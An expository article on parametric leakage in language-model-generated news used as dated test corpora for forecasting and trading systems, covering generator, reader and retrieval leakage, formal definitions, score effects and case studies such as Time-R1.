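# Parametric leakage in LLM-generated news used as a test corpus, and how it is controlled

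## How a dated corpus written by a language model can contain the outcome

Researchers who test forecasting, trading or question-answering systems need dated news for those systems to read, and some have a large language model write it. This risks parametric leakage, which occurs when a model has learned in training about events after the supposed date of an article or forecast, and that knowledge affects the text or the score. Finance has an older and broader term, look-ahead bias, for results inflated by information that was not available at the time of the decision.

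Suppose a researcher takes a model trained on text through 2024 and asks it for business news "as of" January 2020. The model writes an article about manufacturers that depend on a few distant suppliers and would be in trouble if shipments stopped. The article contains no errors, and a reporter could have written it that month. But the model was also trained on years of reporting about the shortages that followed the pandemic, which may be why the article covers this subject. A trading system that reads the article and sells carmakers' shares before March 2020 will seem to have foresight, even though some of that foresight came from the article.

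Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Llama 2-70B, a Meta model with training data into 2023, part of an earnings call that the video-conferencing firm Zoom held on 5 September 2019. They told it to predict the firm's risks for 2020. Some of the risks it listed could have been known at the time, including a webcam vulnerability that had come to light that summer. But it also named the "COVID-19 pandemic", a phrase that did not exist in September 2019. Although risk factors are not news articles, the output is free-form prose about a past date from a model trained later, so the result bears on generated news more directly than most of the evidence on parametric leakage, which comes from models that answer questions or forecast.

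### From prompt to score

The researcher starts with a list of dates and topics. Each date is an as-of date, the day on which an article or forecast is supposed to have been written, and nothing later should influence the text. The researcher then prompts the generator, the language model that writes the articles. Prompts can be very short. For experiments on which news sources models favour, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) cast an OpenAI model as an expert news editor, told it to be "factually sound", and asked for a headline and one paragraph on a given topic, such as a Chicago concert cut short by rain. That prompt names no date, so a prompt for a dated corpus needs at least one more line telling the model what day to write from.

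The researcher stores the generated articles with their dates as the synthetic split of the evaluation dataset. The model or agent under test then reads the articles dated up to the moment of its decision and returns an answer, a probability or a trade. Accuracy is enough to score question answering. Forecasts usually get a Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes coded 0 or 1. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. According to *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), developers usually backtest trading agents by replaying a few months of market history, and report the return and the Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to volatility. A team can use the score during development to debug a system or choose between two designs, or publish it as a final claim about what the system can do.

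The date on a generated article is only a label and does not show when the text was written. Real archives also contain wrong dates. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) drew 17.4 million articles from Common Crawl News, a public collection of crawled news pages. The crawler had gathered them between June 2024 and September 2025, but their declared publication dates ran from 1995 to 2029. The study therefore used the time at which the crawler fetched each page, because a page cannot report events that happened after it was fetched. No timestamp can rule out leakage in this way for a generated article about January 2020, because the article was written after every event it might leak.

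### Why researchers generate news

Copyright is one reason to use generated news instead of real articles. *Infini-News* (2026) offers 1.3 billion processed news articles, but the publishers still hold the copyright, and anyone downloading the corpus must show an institutional affiliation and state a research purpose. For *NeoQA*, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a model write 1,800 articles and could release the whole set under a Creative Commons licence.

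A stored collection of real articles may also contain little about the question being forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable environments for forecasting agents, checks for this by having a language model judge whether a competent forecaster could form a calibrated belief about the outcome from the retrieved articles alone. A generator can fill such a gap in an afternoon, but it draws largely on parametric knowledge, which is what a model holds in its weights from training as opposed to what someone gives it to read. A generated corpus is therefore likely to depend most on the generator's training for the questions with the poorest real coverage.

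Generated text is cheap, but that is less of an advantage than it seems because some real news is free. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) built its forecasting questions from Common Crawl's static monthly snapshots, which can serve as a frozen archive, an unchanging collection of real articles with reliable dates.

A frozen archive gives researchers no control over content. In *To Trade or Not to Trade*, a study from Barclays and the simulation firm Simudyne, Emmanoulopoulos, Olby and colleagues (2025) wanted to see how trading agents behave under cyberattacks and policy announcements that never took place. Their ordinary backtests also used periods after the models' reported training data ended, but they could not rule out that the models had encountered the events in some form. So they had a market simulator produce artificial prices with the statistical properties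 of real ones, and had language models write news to match the price changes. Here synthetic news is used to avoid leakage in the system under test. Whether it introduces leakage of its own depends on what the articles are about and where the right answer comes from.

### Past dates, later dates and invented events

A corpus for past dates covers a period that the generating model's training text also covers, so the model's weights hold both what a reporter could have known in January 2020 and what happened next. *TimeCapsule* (2026) points out that a modern model simulating a Victorian has to suppress the twentieth century throughout. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, found that chatbots asked to simulate it produce recognisable pastiche. Pastiche is a fault of style and does not show that an outcome leaked into the text, but it suggests that a prompt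 does not turn a current model into a period one.

One way to avoid the problem is to set the articles after the generator's cutoff. *Time-R1* (2025), which trained a small model to predict when events happen, planned to test on real news from August 2024 to February 2025 and wanted to keep that news out of the training set. It had the model DeepSeek-V3 write training articles for those months, informed by news from May to July 2024. Articles made this way cannot contain outcomes that the generator never encountered. However, they also hold no evidence about those outcomes beyond extrapolation from the earlier months, so an evaluated system that used them to forecast real events would be relying on guesses.

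The remaining option is to invent the events. Glockner and colleagues had their generator build fictional timelines of ten events each, with fictional people and organisations, and write news from them. They point out that a generator may still retell something that happened and change only the names.

The source of the right answer matters as much as the dates. Whether a real company's share price fell is a fact independent of the corpus, and the generator's training text may have reported it. For a fictional company, the storyline sets the answer, so no model could have learned it before the storyline existed. The Barclays and Simudyne design blends real and fictional events in its news, but a simulated price path decides which trades made money, so recall of the actual market should be of limited help.

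A generator can still reveal an invented outcome too early if the outcome is in its prompt. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, gave models scenes containing a fact that the character could not perceive, and paired each with a twin scene containing a different hidden fact to cancel out the effect of guessing. Across 11 open-weight models, characters used what was said in a language they did not understand 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and speech they could not hear 72 points more often. The models leaked nearly as much when they wrote the line as the scene's author. Five of six proprietary models rarely leaked. Because the hidden fact was in the prompt and not in the weights, the experiment is closer to a generator that writes an early episode with the whole storyline in its prompt than to one that writes about 2020 from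 training. The leak stopped when Zhang gave the models only what the character observes, but a researcher cannot withhold part of a model's weights in the same way.

### Generator, reader and retrieval leakage

Generator leakage is parametric leakage that enters through the text the generator writes. Zhang and Stadie (2026) describe the mechanism for forecasting models in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*. They use the term "bridge data" for text dated between the as-of date and the end of the training data. The later state of the world produced both that text and the outcome, so a model trained on the bridge data can pick up information about the outcome even if the test question never appeared in training. Leakage is the difference between this model and an otherwise identical one trained without the bridge data. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives an example in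 which training data often contain both the report of a loan announcement and later articles on the jump in the share price that followed, so the model learns the two together. The same mechanism applies when the model's output is an article rather than a probability.

Reader leakage occurs when the evaluated system has learned the outcome in training, even if the articles don't reveal it. *Reading or Remembering?* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) gives the example of a model that reads a 2021 statement from the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and may already have learned in training that inflation rose in 2022. The statement is real and correctly dated. The articles can also leak the outcome to a model that has not learned it. A point-in-time model is trained only on text from before a fixed date, so it has no later outcome to recall, but news written by a newer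 model can reveal one. When the same model writes the articles and is tested on them, both leaks may be present, and the score alone does not distinguish them.

Retrieval leakage is later information that reaches the evaluated system through documents or search results, such as a web page updated without a new date. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) distinguished it from what the models remembered from training by using 827 questions that resolved after the training cutoffs of all three models they tested. Without search, later information made up at most 0.6% of the reasoning behind the forecasts, weighted by its influence on them. With date-filtered search, it made up between 16.7% and 18.5%.

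*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey by Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), divides leakage into feature leakage, where the inputs hold information unavailable at decision time, and parametric leakage, where the training data include the outcomes. Leakage through generated news combines the two. It begins in the generator's weights but reaches the evaluated system as an input, so choosing an evaluated system with an early training cutoff does not prevent it.

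The same difficulty shows up in the formal definition. Sarkar and Vafa write an outcome as

Y = μ(X, I) + ε

where X is the text at hand, I is the information available at the as-of date, and ε is the part that nobody could have predicted from either. A forecast shows look-ahead bias if it correlates with ε. They can treat X as independent of ε because X is a real document from the time, such as an earnings call. A generated article offers no such assurance. If X itself correlates with ε, a reader with no memory of the outcome at all will produce forecasts that fail the test.

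How much a generator or a reader can leak depends on when its knowledge ends. The stated cutoff is the last training date a developer reports. The effective cutoff is the date when the model's knowledge of a given subject actually ends, which can be earlier or later. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, explain that developers publish the stated date to tell users when answers become unreliable, not to certify that a test is free of leakage. The stated date may cover only the main training run, while user preference data from later months adds newer facts. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, chose models whose cutoffs came before his test questions and still warned that an advertised cutoff is no guarantee against leakage. Finding the effective cutoff requires a leakage probe, a test that estimates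 how much of a later outcome a model or a text contains.

### What leakage looks like in the articles

The most obvious form of leakage is an outright statement of the outcome. When Sarkar and Vafa repeated their Zoom exercise on 1,000 earnings calls from September to November 2019, "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the outputs, even though the model was instructed to consider only information up to the call. A string search finds such cases. For less obvious ones, Zhang, Chen and Stadie define a claim as leaked if the public could not have known or derived it until after the as-of date. A checker can apply this definition to each claim separately.

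Tone and emphasis can leak the outcome and still pass that check. The Zoom output also mentioned competition as "more companies shift to remote work", which was true in 2019 but mattered far more in 2020. Zhang and Stadie distinguish answer leakage, where the model has memorised the outcome, from evidence leakage, where it has absorbed later information that only correlates with the outcome. A paragraph with a worried tone about suppliers would be evidence leakage.

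Indirect leakage is much harder to prove than outright leakage. Sarkar and Vafa compared risks generated for 2020 with risks generated for 2019 from a matching set of 2018 earnings calls. Mentions of "pandemic" or "disease outbreak" rose from 2.2% to 8.0% of outputs. When "supply chain" was added to the search terms, the share rose from 19.7% to 26.6%, which they read as a sign of subtler leakage. But by subtraction, the share of outputs that mention supply chains and neither disease term rose only from 17.5% to 18.6%. With 1,000 calls in each sample, a gap that small could be due to chance. The disease terms account for most of the increase, so the figures support outright leakage far better than indirect leakage.

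Leakage can also come from the choice of stories. If a generator is asked for ten business stories from February 2023, its choice is influenced by training text in which some of that month's stories have become famous in hindsight. Suppose four of the ten concern deposits at mid-sized American banks, a few weeks before Silicon Valley Bank failed. Each story can be accurate, unremarkable and knowable at the time, but the number of them hints at the failure, and checking articles one at a time will not detect this.

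A generated corpus can also reveal outcomes by leaving out planned events that never happened. Paleka and colleagues observe that news coverage is skewed towards events that occur, that unsurprising non-events are rarely reported, and that a company gets less coverage once it has shut down. They were writing about forecasting questions derived from news, but generators learn from the same skewed record. A real newspaper archive contains many reports of mergers and strikes that never took place, published while they were still possible. If a generator leaves these out, the events its corpus mentions tend to happen, and an evaluated system can score well just by raising its probability for any event it reads about.

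An early cutoff does not fully protect against this last form. Sarkar and Vafa describe a training corpus containing only articles about firms that survived to some later date. Even if every article predated the test, a model trained on this corpus would still overrate small firms, because the small firms that did badly and closed are missing.

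## What leaked outcomes do to a test score

An article that draws only on the public record cannot improve the forecast of a reader who already knows everything that was public on the as-of date, including that day's papers. If an article written by a language model does improve this reader's forecast, some of its content must come from after that date. This is generator leakage, whether the article states the outcome or is only slanted towards it.

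In symbols, let H be what was public at the as-of date, X the generated text and Y the outcome. The corpus is clean if

I(X; Y | H) = 0

and it leaks if this quantity is above zero. The expression is the conditional mutual information, the average amount by which X reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows H. Its usual unit is the bit. Suppose the public record leaves a yes-or-no outcome at even odds. An article that settles the matter then carries one bit. An article that justifies moving to 80% one way or the other carries only about 0.28 bits, but it still cuts the reader's expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16.

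Conditioning on H separates leakage from ordinary usefulness. Real systems do not know all of H, so an article can help them a lot by reporting what was public, without leaking anything. But a generator still leaks if hindsight guides which public facts it chooses, as with the stories about bank deposits before Silicon Valley Bank failed. The measure also captures hindsight in the researcher's own list of topics, and an early training cutoff would not remove that hindsight.

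*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) adapts a stricter definition from computer security. Two runs of a system that have the same data available at the moment of decision must reach the same decision, whatever the later data are. If two histories were identical up to January 2020 and different afterwards, a clean generator would write the same January articles in both, apart from random variation. Fonseca also built a program that checks a trading system's code for such leaks, and it caught all 33 planted leaks. However, inspecting the code cannot rule out leakage through a model's training data. Fonseca describes one channel, re-stamping, in which a later value is relabeled with an earlier, permitted date. A synthetic article dated January 2020 fits that description.

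### Why nobody has a full record of H

In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) recorded every two days what four commercial search services returned for 150 prediction-market questions that were still open. Only 36.8% of the documents had a date, and 6.7% of those dates were later than the day of collection. Only one in five web addresses appeared in the results of more than one service, so a researcher who used a single service would have missed most of what the others found.

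Some public information never gets into articles. One question was about an album's first-week sales, and every service returned projections of at most 46,000 units. The market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000, and the album sold 61,000. Tao and colleagues attribute such cases to signals in sales trackers and streaming counts. A generated article that hinted at strong sales would look like a leak when compared with the news archive, even though traders already had the information.

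Official figures change too. Paleka and colleagues give the example of the energy company Enron, which drastically revised several years of past earnings. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers. The revised figure for 1999 became available only when Enron restated its accounts. For every item of data, Fonseca's framework separately records the date it describes and the date it became available. A generator has no such record, and could easily put the revised figure into an article dated 1999.

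It is also unclear whether the list of test questions belongs in H. Suppose a forecaster is told that it is being tested in 2025, and one question, written in 2021, asks whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question can already have an answer in 2025 only if the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published benchmark had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting.

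In practice, a researcher can use a frozen archive in place of H. This overstates leakage when the archive lacks something that was public, as with the album, and understates it when the archive contains later material labeled with an early date.

### A leak can change which system wins

Suppose a generated corpus leaks the outcome of one question in five, and two forecasting systems read it. System A relies heavily on what it reads. System B makes little use of the leaks but forecasts slightly better on the questions without them.

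| | Probability of true outcome, clean questions | Probability of true outcome, leaked questions | Brier score, clean corpus | Brier score, leaky corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.160 | 0.129 |
| System B | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.144 | 0.140 |

On the clean corpus, A scores 0.40² = 0.160 and B scores 0.38² = 0.144, so B wins with the lower score. On the leaky corpus, A scores 0.8 × 0.160 + 0.2 × 0.05², or about 0.129, and B scores 0.8 × 0.144 + 0.2 × 0.35², or about 0.140. Both scores improve, but A now wins. The order changes here once about 11.5% of the questions leak. Adding the same correction to both scores cannot restore the right order, because the leak helped A much more than B.

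The outcome does not have to leak completely. Zhang and Stadie model a leak as pulling the forecast some fraction w of the way from its honest value to the true outcome. If b₀ is the Brier score of the honest forecast, the leak improves the score by

b₀ · w(2 − w)

When w is one half, this is 75% of the full benefit. If the leaks in the example moved A only halfway to certainty, from 0.60 to 0.80, A would score 0.136 on the leaky corpus and still beat B. The effect also depends on which questions leak. A leak can improve the score by at most 0.01 if an honest forecaster already gives the true outcome 90%, but by up to 0.49 if the honest forecast was 30%.

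To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model further on the same 95 million tokens of text, including news-style documents about questions that had already resolved, except that the documents stated the outcomes in only one copy's text. One document per question that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 documents, the gain ranged from 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions to 0.128 on the hardest fifth, where the formula predicted an even larger gain. This was reader leakage, since the outcomes were in the weights of the model under test. The same arithmetic applies when an article supplies the information, but the experiment does not show how large w would be for a model that reads a hint instead of having trained on it.

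Studies of retrieval leakage come closer, because there the information does arrive as text. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, used 93 yes-or-no questions that opened after the tested model's knowledge ended. The model scored 0.242 with web pages free of later information, almost the same as with no pages, and 0.108 with pages that stated the answer or strongly implied it. In a similar comparison by Tao and colleagues on 60 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 on search results saved while the questions were open, and 0.137 and 0.080 on results that two search services returned afterwards with date filters on. Most of the leaking items were plain statements such as final scores and earnings releases, and El Lahib and colleagues had selected questions for which at least one page gave the answer. A corpus with only scattered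 hints would probably have a smaller effect.

Rankings have changed on ordinary benchmarks as well. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models on 20 benchmarks and looked for questions that the models could reproduce word for word, with their answers, without seeing them in the prompt. When all these items were counted as wrong, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base fell from first place, with an average of 85.2, to last, with 68.6, and the second-place model fell to third. This too is reader leakage. The correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those items anyway, but it shows that models can differ enough in what they have memorised to change their ranking.

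### Invented developments lower scores

A generator that writes about a real month may also make things up. If it reports a merger that never took place, a system that relies on the report scores worse. Suppose a false article lowers system A's probability for the true outcome from 0.60 to 0.20. Its Brier score on that question rises from 0.16 to 0.64. If this happens on one question in fifteen, the losses cancel almost all of A's gain from the leaked fifth, and its overall score returns to about 0.16, the score it would get on a clean corpus, even though leaks or false articles now affect more than a quarter of the questions.

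Articles can also improve a score without any information about the outcome. *The Corroboration Illusion* added five articles per question, all arguing for the same answer, to the news that three forecasting systems read. Only 15% of its 500 questions had resolved "yes". When the articles always argued for "no", one system's Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.217, because the system had been assigning too high a probability to "yes". When they always argued for "yes", its score worsened to 0.451. A generator whose news tends to suggest that little will change could therefore improve scores on a typical set of questions without any knowledge of the future.

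Real news contains honest mistakes, and a corpus without them makes forecasting too easy. Paleka and colleagues raise this point about web pages that publishers later updated. The original version may have pointed to the wrong outcome, so a researcher who discards the updated page also removes misleading evidence that the forecaster would have faced. A generator that leaves out reports of mergers and strikes that never happened removes the same kind of evidence.

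For these reasons, a score alone is not enough to tell whether the corpus was clean. Zhang and Stadie prove a version of this for reader leakage. They show that, given only a model's forecasts and the outcomes, the error the model would have had without leakage could lie anywhere between the observed error and the worst possible error, and adding questions does not narrow that range. Measuring the leak requires something from outside the test, such as a comparable model that had no access to the outcomes.

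### Forecasting models follow what an article reports

A leaked statement affects a score only if the evaluated system uses it. Two studies from 2026 gave forecasting models news articles about events that had not happened and measured how much the models relied on them.

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, tested current models from five companies on 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets. They placed one fabricated article among the passages each model read. When the model's own forecast had pointed the other way, it switched to the article's side in 82% of stock forecasts and 74% of prediction-market forecasts. Some of this is noise, since 17% of such stock forecasts also switched when the model was run again without the article. The fabricated article changed 64% of stock decisions and 52% of prediction-market decisions, while a genuine news article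 in the same position changed 22% and 17%. Most of the effect therefore came from the specific claim rather than from the presence of an extra document.

Each article's direction was set without knowledge of the outcome, and about half of the stock articles turned out to point the right way. Those articles, the closest thing in the study to a leak, raised the share of stock forecasts with the correct direction from 46% to 86%. Articles that pointed the wrong way lowered it from 50% to 15%. Overall accuracy rose only from 48% to 52% because the two effects largely cancelled out.

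The models had little ability to tell which reports to trust. When asked whether a single passage was fabricated, they answered yes for 98% of the fabricated articles but also for 46% of the genuine ones. In the simplest forecasting system, the model based its written reasoning on the fabricated event in 95% of cases and questioned the event in only 6%.

The forecasters in *The Corroboration Illusion* used much smaller models, with seven or eight billion parameters, and the results were similar. One article moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line, and five articles moved 69% to 73%. Balanced articles on the same topics also moved 17% to 32%, so part of the effect comes from adding any relevant text. When the five articles opposed the system's original forecast, the best-calibrated forecaster's Brier score worsened from 0.184 to 0.372. Labeling an article as coming from a major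 news agency rather than an obscure site made almost no difference. Articles by one model also shifted the forecasts of a system built on a different model family, so generator leakage can affect a system unrelated to the generator.

These results are good evidence that a leaked statement would affect the score, but they come from articles directly about the question. In a large synthetic corpus, the system has to find the relevant article first. When Zhang and Stadie put their article into an archive and let the systems search, systems that retrieved once found it in 2% to 15% of runs on the stock questions. Two systems that run many searches found it in about 90% of runs on a subset of those questions. Models also differed in how often they followed the article. Claude Sonnet 5 followed it in 75% of opposing stock forecasts, and Grok 4.20 in 97%. A leaky corpus would therefore favour systems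 that search widely and follow what they find, as system A does in the example.

### Who knew the outcome

What a score means depends on whether the generator, the evaluated system or both had learned the outcome in training.

| | Evaluated system does not know the outcome | Evaluated system knows the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Generator does not know the outcome** | The score reflects reading and forecasting, within the limits of what the articles contain | The articles are clean, but the score may reflect recall |
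| **Generator knows the outcome** | The score may reflect hints in the articles | The score may reflect recall, hints or both |

The score can count as a forecasting result only if neither model knows the outcome, and even then a poor score may just mean that the articles held little evidence. Arunkumar and colleagues, who studied models reading central-bank statements, found that readers with no possible knowledge of the outcome still do not score 0.5, the value expected from guessing, because outcomes cluster in time and words that indicate a date can be informative in themselves. They therefore used these memory-free readers as a baseline for the models they suspected of remembering, comparing both on the same items. A synthetic split needs a similar baseline.

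If the generator knows the outcome but the system being tested does not, a researcher could also run that system on real articles from the same dates and compare the scores. A better score on the generated articles would suggest leakage, though it could also mean that those articles are clearer or more relevant to the question.

If only the evaluated system has memorized the outcomes, controlling what goes into the articles does not make the test score valid. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* addresses this case with a regression test that checks whether a model's forecasts are more accurate where its recall is stronger. The regression measures only the forecasting model's recall, so it could miss outcomes that a different model wrote into the articles.

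When the model that writes the articles and the model that takes the test have both learned the outcome in training, the two effects may not simply add up, because an article can prompt a model to produce information it would not have produced otherwise. This overlap is likely when one recent model does both jobs, and that model may also have a separate advantage on a test it wrote itself. The same corpus can also belong in different cells of the table for different questions. A model trained through 2024 has probably learned who won a national election that year, but may have learned nothing about a vote on a local planning rule.

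### Whether the rule about training data covers the generator

In economics, the usual requirement for tests of this kind comes from Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*. They argue that a model's score on past texts supports a claim about prediction only if there is no "training leakage" between the model's training data and the researcher's sample. For each text r, let D be 1 if the researcher sampled the text and 0 otherwise, let t record whether the model trained on it, and let L be the loss on that text. The condition is

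E[ Σ D · ( q(t | D = 1) / q(t) − 1 ) · L ] = 0

where the sum runs over all relevant texts. Here q(t) is the probability of the text's training status given what the researcher knows about the training data, and q(t | D = 1) is the same probability for a text that the researcher sampled. If sampling a text says nothing about whether the model trained on it, the two are equal and the condition holds. If sampled texts are more likely to be in the training data, and the model does better on those, the test overstates its ability. Ludwig and colleagues compare this with omitted-variable bias, in which a factor missing from an analysis distorts its result.

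In one test on 10,000 bills from the US Congress, GPT-4o predicted from the descriptions alone whether a bill passed the House with 91.2% accuracy and the Senate with 92.5%. Only 7.4% of the bills passed the House and 6.0% the Senate, so always predicting failure would have been slightly more accurate, which makes these figures weaker evidence of leakage than they seem. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4o completed 344 of the descriptions exactly when given the first half of each.

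Synthetic news literally meets the condition. A newly generated article did not exist when the evaluated system's training ended, so the system cannot have trained on it. Ludwig and colleagues accept the same reasoning for confidential documents that never reached the public. But system A's score in the example is inflated, because the condition guarantees only that a score carries over to other texts from the same population. System A would score about 0.129 on further articles from the same generator, but not on newspapers.

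The argument can extend to the generator if one treats the two models as a single system. Ludwig and colleagues define a language model broadly, as anything that learns from a training dataset how to turn one piece of text into another. A generator followed by a forecaster fits this definition because together they turn a date and a topic into a forecast, and their training data are those of both models. Sarkar and Vafa use a similar setup in an example where one model lists a firm's risks and a second model prices them.

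The condition also has to cover more than the sampled texts, because a generator can learn the outcome from later reports alone. Zhang and Stadie make the related point that clean data in a backtest has to be defined by date, not by whether a particular item was in the training set. For generated news, this means the training data of every model that shapes the articles or the forecasts must end before the outcomes are known.

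Some of the remedies Ludwig and colleagues recommend no longer work after this change. Using a model whose weights were public before the events still works, provided that both the generator and the evaluated system meet this requirement. Drawing a random sample from a known collection does not help, because a random sample of leaky articles leaks as much on average as the whole collection. Keeping the articles private does not help either, because the leaked information was already in them before anyone could have published them.

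The extended rule is stricter than the definition based on mutual information, because a generator may have trained on an outcome and still write an article with no trace of it. A researcher who relies on this possibility has to show that the articles contain no such trace, whereas a training cutoff before the outcome would rule one out in advance. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, note that researchers can rarely verify the original condition, even for one model, when developers do not disclose their training data. A synthetic split with a separate generator requires that check for two models.

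## Corpora of LLM-written news set on real or near-future dates

*Time-R1* trained a three-billion-parameter model on 7,000 real New York Times items from January to July 2024 and about half as many items that DeepSeek-V3 wrote for the test months, August 2024 to February 2025. The model estimated the month of each item from its headline and summary.

Each prompt to DeepSeek-V3 named a future month and a newspaper section, and included three real items from that section, chosen at random from May to July 2024. The model returned six new headlines with summaries. Sections appeared in the same proportions as in the newspaper, with 20.8% foreign news and 16.5% business. This procedure kept the test items out of the training set, but it may not have kept out the events they reported, depending on the information in DeepSeek-V3's training data.

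*Time-R1* gives July 2024 as the stated cutoff of its generator, DeepSeek-V3, but reports no test of it. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and an update, V3-0324, in March 2025, so later text could have entered the last stages of training. If it did, a generated article for December 2024 might mention the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and the small model being evaluated could use that to date real reports of the event. Generator leakage would then become reader leakage, because the small model is trained on the generated articles and does not see them during the test. Asking DeepSeek-V3 a few dozen questions about late 2024 would have been a simple first check.

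The evaluated system can also learn which months to expect from the dates on the generated items, regardless of what the generator knew. An answer that is m months off scores e^(−0.1m), plus up to 0.1 for correct formatting. The test covers seven months, so a program that always answered "November 2024" would never be more than three months off and would average at least 0.84. The trained model scored 0.778, DeepSeek-R1 0.750 and the small model before training 0.604. Much of the gain from training may therefore come from learning the range of likely answers. *Time-R1* reports no run without the generated items, which would have shown how much they contributed.

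The real test items also influenced the final model, because the researchers scored a version of it on the test set every ten steps during this stage of training and kept the best one. The effect is probably small, since 100 steps gave only about ten versions to choose from, but a final claim needs a test set that wasn't used to choose the model.

### Scoring generated news by its resemblance to real news

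*Time-R1* also had several models write news for the test months and measured how closely it resembled what the newspaper printed. Each model wrote items on eight themes, such as business and foreign affairs. A filter kept five varied items per theme, or 40 a month. A small embedding model then converted every generated and real item into a list of 384 numbers, with similar lists for items of similar meaning. The score, AvgMaxSim, is

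AvgMaxSim = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(gᵢ, rⱼ)

where gᵢ is the list for the i-th generated item, rⱼ is the list for the j-th real item from the same month, and N is 40. The cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have nothing in common. The formula finds the closest real item for each generated one and averages these best matches.

A model trained on news from January 2025 could repeat that month's headlines and score close to 1. A high score is therefore evidence of forecasting ability only if the generator had no access to reports of the events. When the generated news is meant to be a clean test corpus, a high score is a reason to suspect leakage.

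DeepSeek-V3's own scores show why the cutoff matters. The table compares V3-0324's scores, in percent, with the average for the five other models without the study's training.

| Month | DeepSeek-V3 | Average of five other models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 50.73 | 47.48 | +3.25 |
| September 2024 | 51.77 | 48.62 | +3.15 |
| October 2024 | 48.60 | 47.24 | +1.36 |
| November 2024 | 48.46 | 47.13 | +1.33 |
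| December 2024 | 47.52 | 47.80 | −0.28 |
| January 2025 | 47.71 | 47.85 | −0.14 |
| February 2025 | 46.85 | 46.78 | +0.07 |

DeepSeek-V3 led in the first months after its stated cutoff, but the lead was gone by December. A leak of some text from August and September 2024 into the model would produce this pattern, but so would knowledge of the news up to July, which makes August easier to predict than later months. DeepSeek-R1, built on the same base model, had almost no lead over the other four in August and led by only 1.3 points in September, which counts against a leak in the training the two models share. With only 40 items a month, chance may also explain part of the pattern.

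The similarity score is also coarse. Over the seven months, every model averaged between 47.1% and 48.9%, including the one trained for the study. For January 2025, that model wrote about technology stocks under pressure from new AI products. The item scored 67% against the matching real headline, which was about Chinese AI advances that had alarmed Wall Street investors, although the generated item did not mention China.

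Text can closely resemble a corpus and still lack its facts. In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) trained models on a corpus about invented creatures and had them write more articles of the same kind. Some runs used differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect the model during training. With strong privacy, the articles' resemblance to the corpus, on a standard scale from 0 to 1, fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. They then trained a fresh copy of the model on the generated articles and asked it factual questions about the creatures. Its accuracy was 92.5% after training on the ordinary generator's articles and 3.9% after training on the private one's. AvgMaxSim, like the resemblance measure in that study, relies on embeddings, so it might also give similar scores to a corpus full of later facts and one with none.

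### How much a generator passes on

Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether generated text can stand in for a confidential corpus such as clinical notes. They identify three confounders in earlier tests of this:

- The base model may already know what the test asks.
- The task may be so easy that text in the right style is enough to improve the score.
- A strong generator may teach a weaker model things that were never in the corpus.

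The benchmark therefore asks short factual questions about invented creatures or about news from after the base model's cutoff. It also requires the same base model to write the articles, train on them, and then answer the questions.

*Time-R1* used a generator with 671 billion parameters and evaluated a system with three billion, so the third confounder fully applies. Using one base model for both roles removes that confounder, but leakage can still occur if the model already knows the outcomes. Liu and colleagues avoid this by using events that the base model has never encountered.

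Their news experiment shows that generated articles can pass knowledge of real events from one model to another. They trained a four-billion-parameter generator on about 200,000 articles from September 2025, without privacy protection. They then trained a fresh copy of the base model only on new articles written by the generator. This copy correctly answered 65.5% of questions about the month's events, compared with 14.1% before training and 70.4% for a copy trained on the real articles.

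These figures are for facts that at least 200 of the real articles supported. Coverage made a large difference:

| Questions included | Correct after training on generated articles |
|---|---|
| All questions | 42.7% |
| Facts in at least 200 articles | 65.5% |
| Facts in at least 400 articles | 80.5% |
| Facts in at least 600 articles | 88.7% |
| Facts in at least 800 articles | 94.4% |

Training on the corpus about invented creatures raised accuracy on facts that appeared in only one document from 0.9% to only 2.1%. The outcomes most likely to leak into a generated corpus are therefore probably those the press covered most, such as elections and bank failures.

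An ordinary generated corpus would probably leak less than this. The generator here had just trained on a single month of news, and nobody had asked it to write from an earlier date. The evaluated model also trained on the articles for thousands of steps, whereas a forecasting system usually reads a few of them before it answers.

The results were very different when Liu and colleagues asked one-billion-parameter models for articles about real events of 2025. The prompt told the models to write as an experienced journalist. The models never trained on the real corpus, but over ten rounds a privacy-preserving procedure selected the articles closest to it and had the models paraphrase them. One article announced Taylor Swift as the performer at the Super Bowl half-time show and gave her birthplace as Swansea, Wales. Another advertised souvenirs inspired by the Ice Age, with production due to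 start in Denver on 27 October 2025.

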